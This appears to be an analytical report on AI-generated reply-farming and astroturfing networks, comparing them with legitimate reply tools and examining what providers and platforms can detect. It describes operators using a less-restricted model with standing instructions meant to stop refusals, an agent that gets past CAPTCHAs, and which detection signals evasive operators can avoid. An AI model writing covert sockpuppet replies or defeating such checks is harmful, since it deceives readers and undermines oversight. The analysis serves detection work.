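Anthropic did not publish the prompts, which is the main complaint in the AI Incident Database's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025). (IOCs, or "indicators of compromise", are traces that help investigators recognise an attack.) The article offers guesses at the prompts, including one in which the operator asks what "my bot account" should do about a post. A single call could have exposed the operation if the real prompts were that frank, but investigators may have needed to see many calls together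 if the prompts described the accounts as ordinary people.

### Digital Yard Signs

In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University studied a similar system from the outside. They found at least 686 accounts on X that had together posted more than 130,000 times since early 2024, always in reply to other people's posts. The accounts averaged about 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake.

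The accounts presented themselves as conservative Americans. Their names sounded European, and their profile pictures included families, Christian symbols, military images and Donald Trump. Few accounts had biographies, and those that did used lines such as "Girl Mom :)". Someone had put some care into the profiles, since many banner images matched the profile pictures in style or theme.

The network supported Trump and attacked his Democratic opponents in the presidential race, posting more than 1,000 such replies on several days after late June 2024. It also intervened in five Senate races and one House race, supported a voter identification law in North Carolina and opposed a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty on pandemics. The candidates it backed in two Republican primaries both lost. Its replies mostly gave opinions and rarely contained outright falsehoods.

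Many of the replies were about football, hockey, basketball or baseball rather than politics, and Linvill and Warren think these were probably camouflage. Anyone who looked at such an account's profile would see what seemed to be a sports fan with political opinions. If the same software wrote both kinds of reply, a provider that sampled the software's requests would have seen many harmless ones about sports.

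By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts. But a typical reply got several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would total about 3.9 million views, a rough figure that would count the same reader many times. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to the yard signs American voters put on their lawns, which people see in passing and don't have to answer. Like the commenting accounts on Telegram, these accounts never responded to replies.

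Linvill and Warren doubted that a lone enthusiast could have built the network, and thought its choice of targets didn't suggest a foreign state. They considered a domestic campaign possible, perhaps likely.

Similar networks have appeared since. Alethea's *PromptPasta* describes one that praised the White House press secretary only in replies. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) examine another, very likely run from China, whose AI-assisted accounts pose as Australians, Americans and Filipinos.

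### What the accidental posts show

Nobody seems to have checked the network's replies before they went out. The software sometimes posted remarks addressed to the model's user, which reveal part of the set-up. In May 2024, an account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June, the network switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to have fewer restrictions than most. Dolphin often added a note on how its reply had followed the instructions, and the software posted that too.

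| Subject of the reply | Instruction mentioned in the note |
|---|---|
| WHO pandemic treaty | Urge others to oppose it; no hashtags or emojis |
| "The left's agenda" | Respond from a right-wing perspective |
| Trump and Kamala Harris | Include a hashtag for each of them |
| Immigration | Don't mention Israel |
| A hockey game | Don't repeat the original post |
| A baseball player's return | Don't mention gambling; stay within the character limit |

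So the operator had chosen the stance before the model saw the post. For the treaty, the instructions also specified what readers should do about it. One reply, a self-described "unbiased tweet," praised Trump's economic record and complained that misleading media narratives were helping Harris.

The instructions on hashtags are less consistent. Some required hashtags and others banned them, though the operator may have changed the instructions from topic to topic. The model didn't always follow them either, since its reply about the treaty contained a hashtag despite the ban.

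Linvill and Warren don't explain why the operator ruled out Israel and gambling. Israel divides American conservatives, so mentioning it might have distracted from the message about immigration, and talk of betting might have made the sports replies look like spam, but these are guesses. A list of forbidden topics is weak evidence of deception, because companies give similar lists to the people who run their social media. Still, the bans suggest that somebody was managing a message, which an ordinary hockey fan doesn't need to do.

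The notes are also the best public evidence that the software requests one reply at a time instead of a batch. Each note refers to a single tweet, and the hockey note mentions the original post being answered. None of the notes quoted in the study mentions a batch, or a persona more specific than a right-wing point of view, so the variety in the replies may have come mostly from the posts they answered. But the study quotes only a handful of notes, and each is the model's possibly inaccurate paraphrase of its instructions.

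Other fragments matched a published set of standing instructions meant to stop Dolphin from refusing requests. The instructions didn't always work, and the network posted at least one refusal as a reply.

### What 130,000 replies cost

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose that each reply takes about 350 tokens, 300 for the post and instructions that go into the model and 50 for the reply that comes out. Then:

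130,000 replies × 350 tokens = 45.5 million tokens

Of these, 39 million are input and 6.5 million are output. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens as of October 2026. The cost is therefore:

(39 × $0.10) + (6.5 × $0.50) = $3.90 + $3.25 = $7.15

The network's operator paid a different amount in 2024, before these models and prices existed. Prices have been falling quickly. The same work would cost $15.60 on the older GPT-5.6 Luna at the rates reported in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), down from about $78 before a cut of roughly 80 per cent.

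A more elaborate system would still be cheap. Using a model to screen ten posts for every one it answered, at 300 input tokens and a few output tokens per post, would add a little over $40 at the GPT-6 Luna rates.

Accounts cost more than the text, even though they are cheap to buy. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a basic fake account on X sold for an average of 1.3 euro cents in 2025, so 686 accounts would cost about €9.

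Keeping fake accounts is harder than buying them. X removed, within five weeks, 82 per cent of those the researchers identified. An operator who lost accounts at that rate and replaced them every five weeks would need about 4,000 to keep 686 running for eight months, at a total cost of roughly €53. Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any accounts from the network they studied, so its operator probably had better accounts than the cheapest on the market, or used them more carefully.

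Better accounts need more upkeep. The software behind the Malaysian platform made new accounts behave like real ones for a while before using them, and regularly renewed their cookies and IP addresses (the data that websites use to recognise a browser and its connection). Anthropic doesn't say what this cost. For a small network, the largest expense is probably the time people spend setting up the accounts and maintaining the software, since an hour of a programmer's work could easily cost more than $7.15.

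Automation saves a lot of writing time. At one minute each, a person would need about 2,170 hours to write 130,000 replies, more than a year of full-time work.

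## Which honest tools and users ask for nearly the same thing?

Ordinary businesses also use software that collects other people's posts, sends them to a language model and gets back short replies. Suppose a café on the mayor's car-free high street receives forty comments and reviews in a week. Its manager pastes them into a chatbot and asks for a friendly answer of under 30 words to each, one per line. That request has five of the seven parts of the invented request about the mayor: source posts, a number, a length limit, a tone and an output format. It arguably has a stance too, since all forty replies will present the café favourably. Only the different voices are missing, because every reply will appear under the café's name.

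Another difference is that the café wants one reply to each of forty posts, while the mayor's supporter wants twenty replies to a single post. A provider can see this difference in a typed request, but not when software handles one post at a time. The café's software and the software behind Denise would each send one post and ask for one reply.

### Brand inboxes and suggested replies

Companies that get a lot of comments often handle them in a shared inbox, which gathers messages from several social networks. Sprout Social and Hootsuite both sell such inboxes with AI features. According to Sprout Social's *What AI and automation features are available in Sprout and Influencer Marketing?*, an employee can have an OpenAI model rework a reply in one of four tones. The employee decides what to say, because the tool starts from text they have already written or proposed. Hootsuite's tool does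 more of the writing. Hootsuite's *Boost inbox efficiency with Smart Replies* (2025) explains that it suggests replies to comments, mentions and private messages.

In both products, the company replies from its own account, usually to someone who has contacted or mentioned it. Sprout Social's *Using AI and automation in Sprout* lists a feature that sends replies to a colleague for approval, so a second person may check them first.

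YouTube offers a similar tool to people who run channels. It suggests replies to comments on creators' own videos, and the newer suggestions imitate the creator's tone and style, based on their recent comments on the channel. According to YouTube's *Use comment reply suggestions*, the creator selects a suggestion, edits it if necessary and clicks "Reply". An instruction to write in a particular person's voice is therefore ordinary when that person is the one posting.

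The influence operation for hire let Claude decide whether to answer a post, and even that decision has an everyday equivalent. Sprout Social has a model that sorts incoming messages and reviews by whether they need a response, so that staff don't miss the ones that do (Sprout Social's *Response Recommended Model Card* gives its release date as December 2025). The resemblance is limited because Sprout's model sorts what a company receives, while the operator asked Claude what an invented person would do about a stranger's post.

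Some tools help companies reply to posts outside their own inboxes. According to SourceForge, SuggestReply analyses conversations on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit and drafts replies in a company's "brand voice". In its hands-on mode, the user picks the posts to answer and can adjust each draft. The people who receive these replies may never have contacted the company, but if the replies come from its official account, they can at least see who wrote them.

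When a café praises its coffee under its own name, readers can discount the praise. They lose that protection if the praise comes from an account that hides the connection, and a small change in the request can make that difference. For example, a restaurant that asks for twenty replies to its reviews is doing customer service, but if it asks for twenty reviews, it is probably faking them.

Campaign staff come closer to the invented request. The mayor's press officer might ask for twenty supportive comments of under twelve words, pick the best one and post it from the mayor's official page. The press officer might even ask for them to sound like different people, to get a real choice. The request would then have all seven parts, yet result in only one comment, posted from a politician's own account. The use would become much more doubtful if the press officer sent the other nineteen to volunteers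 to post as their own.

### Replies written for study, teaching and fiction

A researcher may also need the whole request, including the different voices. Someone repeating Lewandowsky and colleagues' experiment on climate blogs today could reasonably have a model write the comments. The prompt would supply a blog post and ask for ten civil comments from ten different people, all rejecting climate science. The wording would not distinguish it from an operator's request, because an experiment on astroturfing needs comments that look like astroturfing.

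Most such comments never reach the public. Participants read them on a page that the researchers control, or only software reads them, as in Olejnik's test of eight personas. But the discontinued field experiment took place on a live forum, so someone who truthfully says they are doing research may still intend to post the replies under false identities.

Programmers need invented comments too. Someone building a comment section has to check that it can handle long replies, emojis and a hundred people writing at once, and someone building a filter for fake accounts needs realistic fakes to test it on. X, formerly Twitter, has released a related tool called "Playground", which imitates X's API on a developer's own computer, with realistic mock data, so that developers can test their software without touching the real network. A prompt for test comments may ask for a large number of comments,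 many usernames and a format that a program can read. These requests are routine in software testing, although they can look suspicious in a list of warning signs.

A teacher planning a lesson on fake comments could want exactly the mayor's batch. A novelist might want thirty furious comments under an article about a disgraced headmaster. A game maker whose players scroll through a fictional social network might want several hundred, each labelled with a character's name, age and opinions. The game maker's character file could look much like the persona file in Anthropic's case.

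A novelist who asks for replies to a post has usually invented the post too, so the request is not strictly a reply-farming request. An operator has to answer real posts to reach real readers. A real source post is some evidence against a fictional purpose, but it hardly helps distinguish operators from teachers and researchers, who often have good reason to use real news.

### "Reply guys" and product plugs

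"Reply guy" is internet slang for someone, typically a man, who constantly replies to strangers' posts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) complained that AI bots were answering people's tweets with banal commentary, often ending with a question to provoke a response. He then discovered that people call the programs behind these bots "reply guy tools".

Like operators, people who use these tools reply to strangers' posts to reach their audiences, in this case hoping to gain followers. This is engagement farming, and the account's owner may be open about who they are. One person commenting on a thousand posts doesn't create a false crowd under any of them. The deception is smaller and more personal, because the author of a post thinks that someone has read it and is curious, and spends time answering a program.

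Some products go further, such as ReplyGuy, which 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* examined. A customer enters a company's name and web address, and the software suggests keywords, then mentions the product in Reddit and Twitter conversations that contain those keywords. In the service's own examples, two Reddit accounts, both controlled by the software, recommended the same text-to-voice product.

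By default, ReplyGuy posted from what it called its "pool of high quality Twitter and Reddit accounts", but customers could connect their own account to have the replies come from the brand. Replies from the brand's account are unrequested advertising, while those from the pool are astroturfing, because they appear to come from satisfied users with no connection to the company. The language model could receive the same prompt in both cases, because the account is chosen after the text is written.

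Reddit told 404 Media that it would treat this sort of activity as spam or content manipulation, both of which break its rules. It had already banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder had given as examples.

Savannah Feder, founder of the marketing start-up Astral, posted a video demonstrating a different method, in which an AI agent operated a web browser as a person would. According to Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit*, the agent logged in to Reddit, opened a forum for product managers, searched for posts about "user research" and wrote a reply promoting a product "without sounding too sales-y".

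That last aim is harder to judge than it looks, because any decent copywriter tries not to sound like a salesman. This is just good style on a company's own page, but on a forum where members ask one another for advice, it can hide that a reply is an advertisement unless the account discloses its connection to the company. Gizmodo doesn't mention whether the account in the video did.

Asked why Astral used a browser instead of Reddit's API, Feder said that Reddit and other sites restrict the use of their APIs for automated tasks. She also said that the agent could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Astral's makers evidently knew that the sites did not want this activity. But a company can break a forum's rules on automation without pretending to be several people, and a single demonstration doesn't show how many customers used the tool or how.

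Product promoters may not need people to read their comments. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking (experimenting on one's own body to improve health or performance) said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been covertly spamming the forum so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts. If they are right, likes and shares wouldn't measure the effect of this kind of reply-farming at all, because a chatbot might repeat the recommendation to people who never open the thread.

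### Impact

The press officer's nineteen spare comments are essentially what an app called Impact offered to distribute. 404 Media's *AI-Powered Social Media Manipulation App Promises to 'Shape Reality'* described the prototype in October 2024, after a reporter watched demonstration videos and read a document for prospective users.

An organiser filled in a form with a link to a post, the action supporters should take, talking points and a description of the target audience. For each supporter, the software generated a "seed", a short instruction on tone, length and approach. One seed was to write a calm, longer reply with historical context, another to write a frustrated one with capital letters, and a third to write a very short, meme-like one with a trending hashtag. A language model turned the talking points and the seed into a draft. The supporter received a notification on their phone,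 copied the draft and pasted it under the post.

The app had all seven parts of the invented request, divided between the organiser's form and the seeds. The talking points fixed the stance, while the seeds supplied the voices, which according to the demonstration was meant to make the messages appear to come from different perspectives.

The demonstration used a made-up organisation called Stop Anti-Semitism. It targeted an accurate tweet about the International Court of Justice's opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territories is illegal. The talking points attacked the court and denied its jurisdiction. Dana, an imaginary supporter, nevertheless got a notification to "correct any misinformation". When 404 Media asked why, Sean Thielen, who built the app with Dmitry Shapiro, said he had been lazy and clicked on the first search result for "Israel". That may well be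 true, but it also shows that the system could send people to argue with a post on the basis of very little information about it.

Impact's makers included a section in the document on why it was not unethical. They argued that the "bad guys" engage in coordinated *inauthentic* behaviour, Meta's term for groups that mislead people about who they are or what they are doing, while Impact would help real volunteers with "coordinated authentic behavior". Shapiro told 404 Media that coordination is not bad in itself, since groups can turn up to help as well as to harass. Thielen thought the platforms would never clean themselves up, so somebody had to give ordinary people a way to act together.

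Political groups have long given their supporters words to use, in petitions, form letters and chants. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, told 404 Media that AI could help people express their real views and bring more of them into public debate, though he also worried that they would pass on text they hadn't checked. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller case for this use. It argues that wealthy interests already buy attention through advertising and influencers, and that isolated citizens might pool theirs much as workers do in a union. It also suggests that someone with little education could compete with a professional lobbyist, and that under an authoritarian government, thousands of people posting at once might be safer than one person posting first.

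Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, objected to the word "authentic". Researchers usually use it for posts by ordinary people rather than bots or paid posters, but Impact seemed to use it for any post that came from a real person's account and reflected their views, even if a machine had written it. Lewis was willing to call the scheme astroturfing, and expected such tools to favour whoever could pay for them.

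Kunst and colleagues, who call this kind of system "cyborg propaganda", argue that the main deception is hiding from readers that one organiser told everybody to post. Borrowed words may be forgivable when so many people draft with AI. Supporters who carry identical signs at a rally show that they are working together, and Impact's seeds removed that clue. Impact openly described the intended effect in its document, explaining that people "saying the same thing in different words" from many accounts could influence what trends.

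The second objection seems better than the first, but readers still learn more from a real supporter's organised reply than from a sockpuppet's. If twenty people join a campaign for the mayor and each agrees to post, the town does contain twenty supporters. Readers would be wrong to assume that these were twenty ordinary residents who happened to see the article, since the organiser sent only people already known to agree. A line such as "posted with Friends of the Mayor" would correct most of that error without stopping anyone from taking part. It would also make the replies less effective, which is presumably why Impact's sample drafts included nothing like it.

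Kunst and colleagues propose four conditions that would make such a tool defensible:

- Poor groups can use it on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can see who is behind an instruction, who paid for it and what it is for.
- They can substantially change the text.
- The organiser is identifiable and makes the same disclosures as other political spenders.

They conclude that the commercial tools now on sale fail all four. That verdict is sweeping, given that they know the products partly from marketing material. They treat this material as evidence of what companies say their tools can do, not of how customers use them. Impact's record is mixed. Supporters pasted the text themselves and were free to rewrite it, but Thielen's video presented the ease of tapping "copy" as a selling point.

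Impact seems never to have launched publicly. Its document mentioned pilot projects, but Shapiro told 404 Media that this was "loose language". At the time, only eight people had downloaded the app, and nobody had posted any of its text.

The idea has continued without it. Thielen said that the prototype had taken him a couple of weekends, so others could easily build their own. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post from their own account. It has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite Greenfly, which advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates". They say that recruiting real people is now the expensive part, and that some campaigns encourage users to report the political leanings of their friends and neighbours to help find more recruits.

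### Where X drew its line

X has published more detailed rules on AI replies than the other platforms discussed here, and it enforced them more and more aggressively during 2026. The rules depend mainly on whether a person sends the reply and whether the recipient invited it.

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid software to post automatically about trending topics or to try to influence them. They also forbid automated replies to strangers, including replies to any post that contains a certain keyword. A program may answer people who have clearly asked to hear from it, for instance people who replied to the account's own post. It may then send only one reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. Running a bot that writes its replies with AI requires X's written approval first.

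X's *Developer Guidelines* also require disclosure. An automated account must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a human manages. Even an approved AI bot may not impersonate a human. Denise would break several of these rules, but they would also stop the café's software from automatically replying to someone who had complained about the queue without addressing the café.

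Until early 2026, X relied largely on developers to follow such rules. On 23 February it built part of them into the API. Software can now reply to a post only if the post's author has "summoned" the replying account by mentioning it or quoting one of its posts. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, lists the change under a heading about spam generated by language models. Cubbins (2026) reported for the technology site PiunikaWeb that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called the campaign "Operation Kill the bots" and described this first step as closing "the front door".

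The limit applies to the plans that developers can sign up for themselves, but not to Enterprise access, which large customers negotiate with X. Cubbins adds that approved public utility apps are also exempt. Accounts can still reply to their own posts, so threads work as before, and software can still publish ordinary posts. The limit was still in force at the end of August 2026, according to OpenTweet, which sells posting software.

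Some legitimate products lost functions. Ordinal, which makes a tool for managing posts, had to tell customers that its tool could no longer comment from an account unless that account had written the original post or the post's author had tagged or quoted it. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* reports that X recommended that companies needing uninvited replies, for moderation or large-scale customer service, consider Enterprise access. X sells that access, so it has a financial interest in the recommendation. An honest small business therefore faces a technical barrier that a big one can pay to avoid, although X's written rules on unsolicited replies make no exception for size.

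In April, X also removed quote posts, likes and follows from the self-service plans, which stopped developers from quoting a post when they couldn't reply to it. Publishing an ordinary post through the API now costs $0.015, or $0.20 if it contains a link. At the lower price, publishing 130,000 posts would cost $1,950, more than 270 times the $7.15 it might cost to have a model write them.

Operators don't have to use the API. An agent like Astral's works through the browser instead. X prohibits this under threat of permanent suspension, but has to detect it to enforce the rule. Someone who gets twenty comments from a chatbot and pastes them in by hand, from twenty accounts, doesn't use the API either, so its limit doesn't apply. X's daily limits for non-paying users, 50 posts and 200 replies according to Social Media Today, would hardly restrict such a person. Even Trolling Stone's quota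 of 20 posts a day per account is well within those limits.

In July 2026 Bier announced that X had found and removed 42,000 accounts that were "automating replies using chatbots". He wrote that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" ran counter to the company's mission. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected his posts from the following day or so. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, and some spammers had been generating their replies with Grok, X's own chatbot.

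The figure of 42,000 accounts is small compared with X's other bot removals. In October 2025, Bier announced that X had removed 1.7 million bots involved in reply spam, about forty times as many. In April 2026, he said that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, suspending 42,000 takes less than three and a half hours. X has not published a list of the 42,000 accounts or explained how it identified them, so outsiders can't check how many were really automated. At least one user complained of a mistaken spam notice and got the account back about 12 hours after asking for a review.

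Bier wrote that most of the 42,000 had been posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from technology companies. He also wrote that 99.99 per cent of all spam on X is economically motivated, though he probably chose that figure for emphasis and didn't measure it. If it is even roughly right, most automated requests for replies to strangers come from engagement farmers and advertisers, and a provider that assumed a political plot behind each one would nearly always be wrong.

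The figure is less reassuring for two reasons. X's count of spam leaves out any sockpuppet that X mistakes for a real person. Economically motivated operators can also run political influence operations, as the marketing firm behind High Five did when it praised President Marcos, presumably for pay.

**A human in the loop.** Marketers quickly turned Bier's phrase into practical advice. In *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*, Fernandez (2026) told companies to check whether each tool can publish a message that no person has approved. Drafting with AI passes this test, but a program that automatically sends strangers replies triggered by a keyword fails it. As Social Media Today noted, X was promoting Grok as a writing aid while promising action against bots, so it evidently doesn't object to AI drafting.

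The test is a sensible way to reduce spam but a poor guide to deception. Impact had a human in the loop for every reply, and so does anyone who pastes comments into sockpuppet accounts by hand. A clearly labelled bot that answers people who ask it for the weather has no human in the loop and deceives nobody. Kunst and colleagues identify a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it. A quick glance before posting may therefore remove the duty to disclose.

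X's position on organised groups of real people is less clear. When 404 Media reported on Impact, X's spam policy banned coordinated attempts to influence conversations artificially through multiple accounts, but allowed people to coordinate to express support for or opposition to a cause. 404 Media could not tell which clause would apply to Impact, and X did not answer its questions.

### The uses compared

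The table compares these uses with High Five. Its columns describe what happens after the model writes the text, so a provider usually can't fill them in from the prompt alone.

| Use | Name on the reply | Who approves it | Invited? | Accounts posting | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand inbox | The company's | An employee, sometimes a second reviewer | Usually | One | Who is speaking, though not always that AI helped |
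| YouTube suggestions | The creator's | The creator | Yes, by a comment on the channel | One | Who is speaking, though not that AI helped |
| Campaign drafts for an official page | The politician's | Campaign staff | Often not | One | Who is speaking |
| Fiction, teaching and most research | Invented people's | The author, teacher or researcher | Not applicable | None | Usually that the comments are invented, though research participants may not know at first |
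| Labelled bot under X's rules | The bot's | X approves the AI bot, not each reply | Yes | Usually one | That it is automated and who runs it |
| "Reply guy" tool | Usually the user's | The user or nobody | No | Often one | Who owns the account, but not that software wrote the reply |
| ReplyGuy's account pool | Apparently unconnected users' | Apparently nobody | No | Several | Neither the client nor the automation |
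| Astral's demonstration | A Reddit user's | Not reported | No | One shown | Not reported |
| Impact | Real supporters' | Each supporter | No | One per supporter | Who is posting, but not who organised it |
| High Five | Fake or unexplained accounts' | The operator | No | Dozens | Neither the client nor the coordination |

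## How much does the number of replies reveal?

A provider usually can't tell from a prompt whose names will appear on the replies, but it can often see how many the user wants. A large number is the most obvious warning sign in a reply-farming request, because thirty comments on one news item look like more than any honest person could need. The number is also easy to misread, since "volume" can mean four different quantities.

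| Quantity | In the mayor's case | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per prompt | The user asks for 20 comments at once | The provider |
| Prompts per day | The user sends 15 such prompts on Sunday | The provider, if they all come from one customer account |
| Replies per source post | All 20 comments are meant for one article | The provider, if the prompt makes this clear; the platform, once they appear |
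| Replies posted | 12 of the 20 go online | The platform |

A request can be high on one of these measures and low on another. The café manager's forty replies go to forty different posts. Denise's software requests one reply per prompt but may send thousands of prompts a day.

The number of replies under the same post matters most to readers, because many replies there can falsely suggest a crowd. Someone who asks for ten possible replies to one article may, like the mayor's press officer, want to pick the best. That explanation fails if the user plans to post all ten. One account that posted ten versions of the same opinion would look ridiculous, so the replies need several names, which might belong to sockpuppets or, as with Impact, to real supporters.

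Many prompts don't show which plan the user has. "Write 20 comments" fits both plans, and an operator can easily type "give me 20 options". A user who says all twenty will go under the same post gives much better evidence, because hardly anyone would say this if it weren't true.

### Batches of fifty

In 2024, posters working for a network in Rwanda accidentally revealed the size of one of their batches. Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Old Despots, New Tricks*, exposed the network, which used at least 464 accounts on X to support President Paul Kagame and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), and had posted more than 650,000 messages since January. Some posters had pasted in their instructions to ChatGPT, or its answer, along with the text they meant to post. Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) quotes an answer that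 offered "50 content ideas" for thanking the RPF, each ending with the hashtag #ThanksPK.

The network flooded discussions of "Rwanda Classified", a journalistic investigation that covered the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan reporter who had criticised the government. Morgan Wack explained in allAfrica (2024) that most earlier networks had given themselves away by posting the same text from many accounts. The Rwandan accounts rarely repeated each other word for word, because ChatGPT generated many similar messages on each subject.

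An operation that requests replies in large batches needs few prompts. If ChatGPT had written all 650,000 messages in batches of fifty, and each message had been posted once, the network would have needed 13,000 prompts. That is fewer than 90 a day over about five months. If each of the 464 accounts had its own ChatGPT login, each login would have sent one prompt every five days or so. Nobody knows how much of the text ChatGPT wrote or how many logins the network used, but at rates like these, a limit on prompts per day could miss a very large operation.

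OpenAI followed up on Clemson's findings and banned the ChatGPT accounts involved. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes batches of short comments, usually with hashtags, which a range of accounts then posted on X. Some of these accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour. Clemson's 464 accounts averaged only about nine messages a day, so looking only at the average would have missed the most suspicious accounts.

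None of the posts OpenAI found drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. But the operators may have posted in volume to make their hashtags trend, as OpenAI suggested. A trending hashtag would put their posts in front of people who didn't follow them. OpenAI at times saw at least one of the hashtags among Rwanda's top ten trends, although other people were using them too. For this purpose the total number of posts matters, and it makes little difference whether they are replies or where they appear.

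The volume of posts also made the network easier to recognise. OpenAI compared the network's output to a theme and variations, since there are only so many ways to say in one or two sentences that the RPF has been good for Rwanda. A model can produce more variations than a person would, but the more it produces, the more they resemble one another. Anyone who collects the posts can see this repetition, as can a provider that compares a user's batches, but it hardly shows in a single batch of ten.

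Batches of fifty turned up again in Kenya. Anthropic banned an account whose user asked Claude for exactly 50 tweets at a time, some praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and others claiming that the opposition was falling apart. The user supplied the talking points and hashtags. Claude wrote the tweets with their characters counted, and in several sessions it added a button for copying them all.

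The same user ran the same template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan shops, so the batch size didn't distinguish the political work from the commercial work. The instructions revealed more, because the user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign.

Fifty may just be a convenient round number. A provider that treated requests for 30 or more replies as suspicious would have flagged both of these users, but not the mayor's batch of 20 or the Bangladeshi program that asked for 15 headlines at a time.

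### The Telegram network

Someone who can count only what appears online has different evidence, as the Telegram study by DFRLab and OpenMinds shows. The researchers collected 2.9 million comments posted between January 2024 and April 2025 on 110 channels associated with occupied areas. They found 3,634 accounts that behaved like bots, then searched more channels for comments by the same accounts. This gave them 316,790 bot comments from channels tied to occupied Ukraine.

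The accounts posted an average of 84 comments a day in those channels, with a median of 50. Using these figures to show that bots post more than people do would be partly circular. The researchers treated an unusually high number of comments as one sign of a bot, so bots that commented less were less likely to enter the sample.

The daily average is also hard to interpret because 316,790 comments from 3,634 accounts is only about 87 comments per account over the whole fifteen months. An average of 84 a day fits those totals only if most accounts were active in these channels for very few days, or if the average is weighted toward the busiest accounts. DFRLab doesn't explain how it calculated the average. Many of the accounts may well have been short-lived, since Telegram removes new accounts that post unusually often. The bots that lasted mostly posted less.

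One account lasted only one day, 11 May 2024. Between 9.49 am and 11.47 pm it posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats, an average of one every 36 seconds. Unlike most of the network, it adapted its comments to the conversation and replied to earlier messages. No person could keep that up for fourteen hours. Only 29 of the comments were in channels from the occupied territories, so researchers who looked only there would have seen a busy but believable commenter.

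Of the 316,790 comments, only 106,598, about a third, had unique wording. Different accounts posted one message about the threat of a third world war 103 times across the occupied channels. An operator can therefore post far more replies than a model has written. If the mayor's supporter reused text at the same rate, a batch of twenty would supply about sixty comments. The press officer's batch of twenty supplied one. The number of replies requested may therefore be much lower or much higher than the number readers will see.

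A few replies can be enough to make a single thread look one-sided. DFRLab published a screenshot of a post with six comments, five of them from bots promoting the same story about drone attacks on civilian infrastructure. Anyone who read that thread saw what looked like near-unanimous local opinion. A user who wanted the same effect could ask a chatbot for five replies, which is fewer than many people ask for when they can't decide on a caption.

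### Daily limits

Researchers have long tried to identify bots by how much they post. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) discusses an earlier study's threshold of 50 tweets a day and calls such fixed limits somewhat arbitrary. For the 2018 study's own sample, two defensible methods gave limits that differed by a factor of three: a statistical test for outliers put the limit at 54 tweets a day, while treating the most active 5 per cent of users as suspicious put it at 165. The researchers chose the higher figure to reduce errors.

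A limit of 50 would miss roughly half of the activity on Telegram, where the median was also 50, even though the researchers had picked many of the accounts for posting a lot. It would miss almost all of the Clemson network that supported Donald Trump, because its 686 accounts averaged less than one post a day each.

A dishonest campaign may produce few posts per account because the platform suspends the accounts early. In 2026 X said that Chinese bots had fuelled opposition to data centres in America. Darren Linvill of Clemson checked the claim by searching for a hashtag about capacity auctions that was visible in X's screenshots. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found 90 posts, all from January, by accounts that had each posted two or three times before X suspended them. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement.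 The campaign was harmless in this case because of its low volume.

### Posting times

The hours at which the Telegram bots commented did not distinguish them from other users either. The researchers compared the bots' comments with an equally large random sample of other users' comments from the same channels and found no significant difference in the time of day. DFRLab concluded that the operators had scheduled the bots to comment during normal daytime hours.

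Part of the match may have a simpler explanation. Bots that comment on new posts have to wait for somebody to publish one, and channels publish mostly during the day. Even bots with no schedule would therefore comment mostly when people are awake.

The comparison also pools thousands of accounts, so it can hide odd behaviour by any one of them. The account that commented every 36 seconds was active during plausible hours. It was suspicious because of its speed, which a chart of the whole network's activity by hour wouldn't show.

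Posting times were more useful in Rwanda, where most of the network's messages went out during working hours, with fewer at weekends. Africa Confidential took this as a sign that people were posting as part of their day jobs. A president's ordinary supporters would presumably have more time to post in the evening. But social media managers also work office hours, so the pattern suggests paid work without showing that it is covert.

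### Length limits

On Telegram, the bots wrote longer comments than real people did, although very short replies are supposed to be typical of planted comments. The researchers again compared the bots' comments with an equally large random sample from the same channels. The bots' comments averaged 120 characters, nearly three times the length of "About time someone stood up for pedestrians". The users behind High Five and Tech and Tariffs, however, did ask for very short replies.

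DFRLab doesn't say why, but one likely reason is that real commenters often have very little to say. A resident whose water has come back on might type "finally", while a bot has to mention the water, praise the administration's hard work and perhaps bring up Russia. Language models also tend to write complete sentences unless told not to, and the researchers noticed that many of the bots' comments were oddly formal.

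A word limit mainly shows that the user knows what comments look like. If long replies look artificial, an operator has a reason to limit them to ten words, but so do honest users. A café manager doesn't want a paragraph under every review, and a student who needs realistic comments for a mock-up wants them to be as short as real ones.

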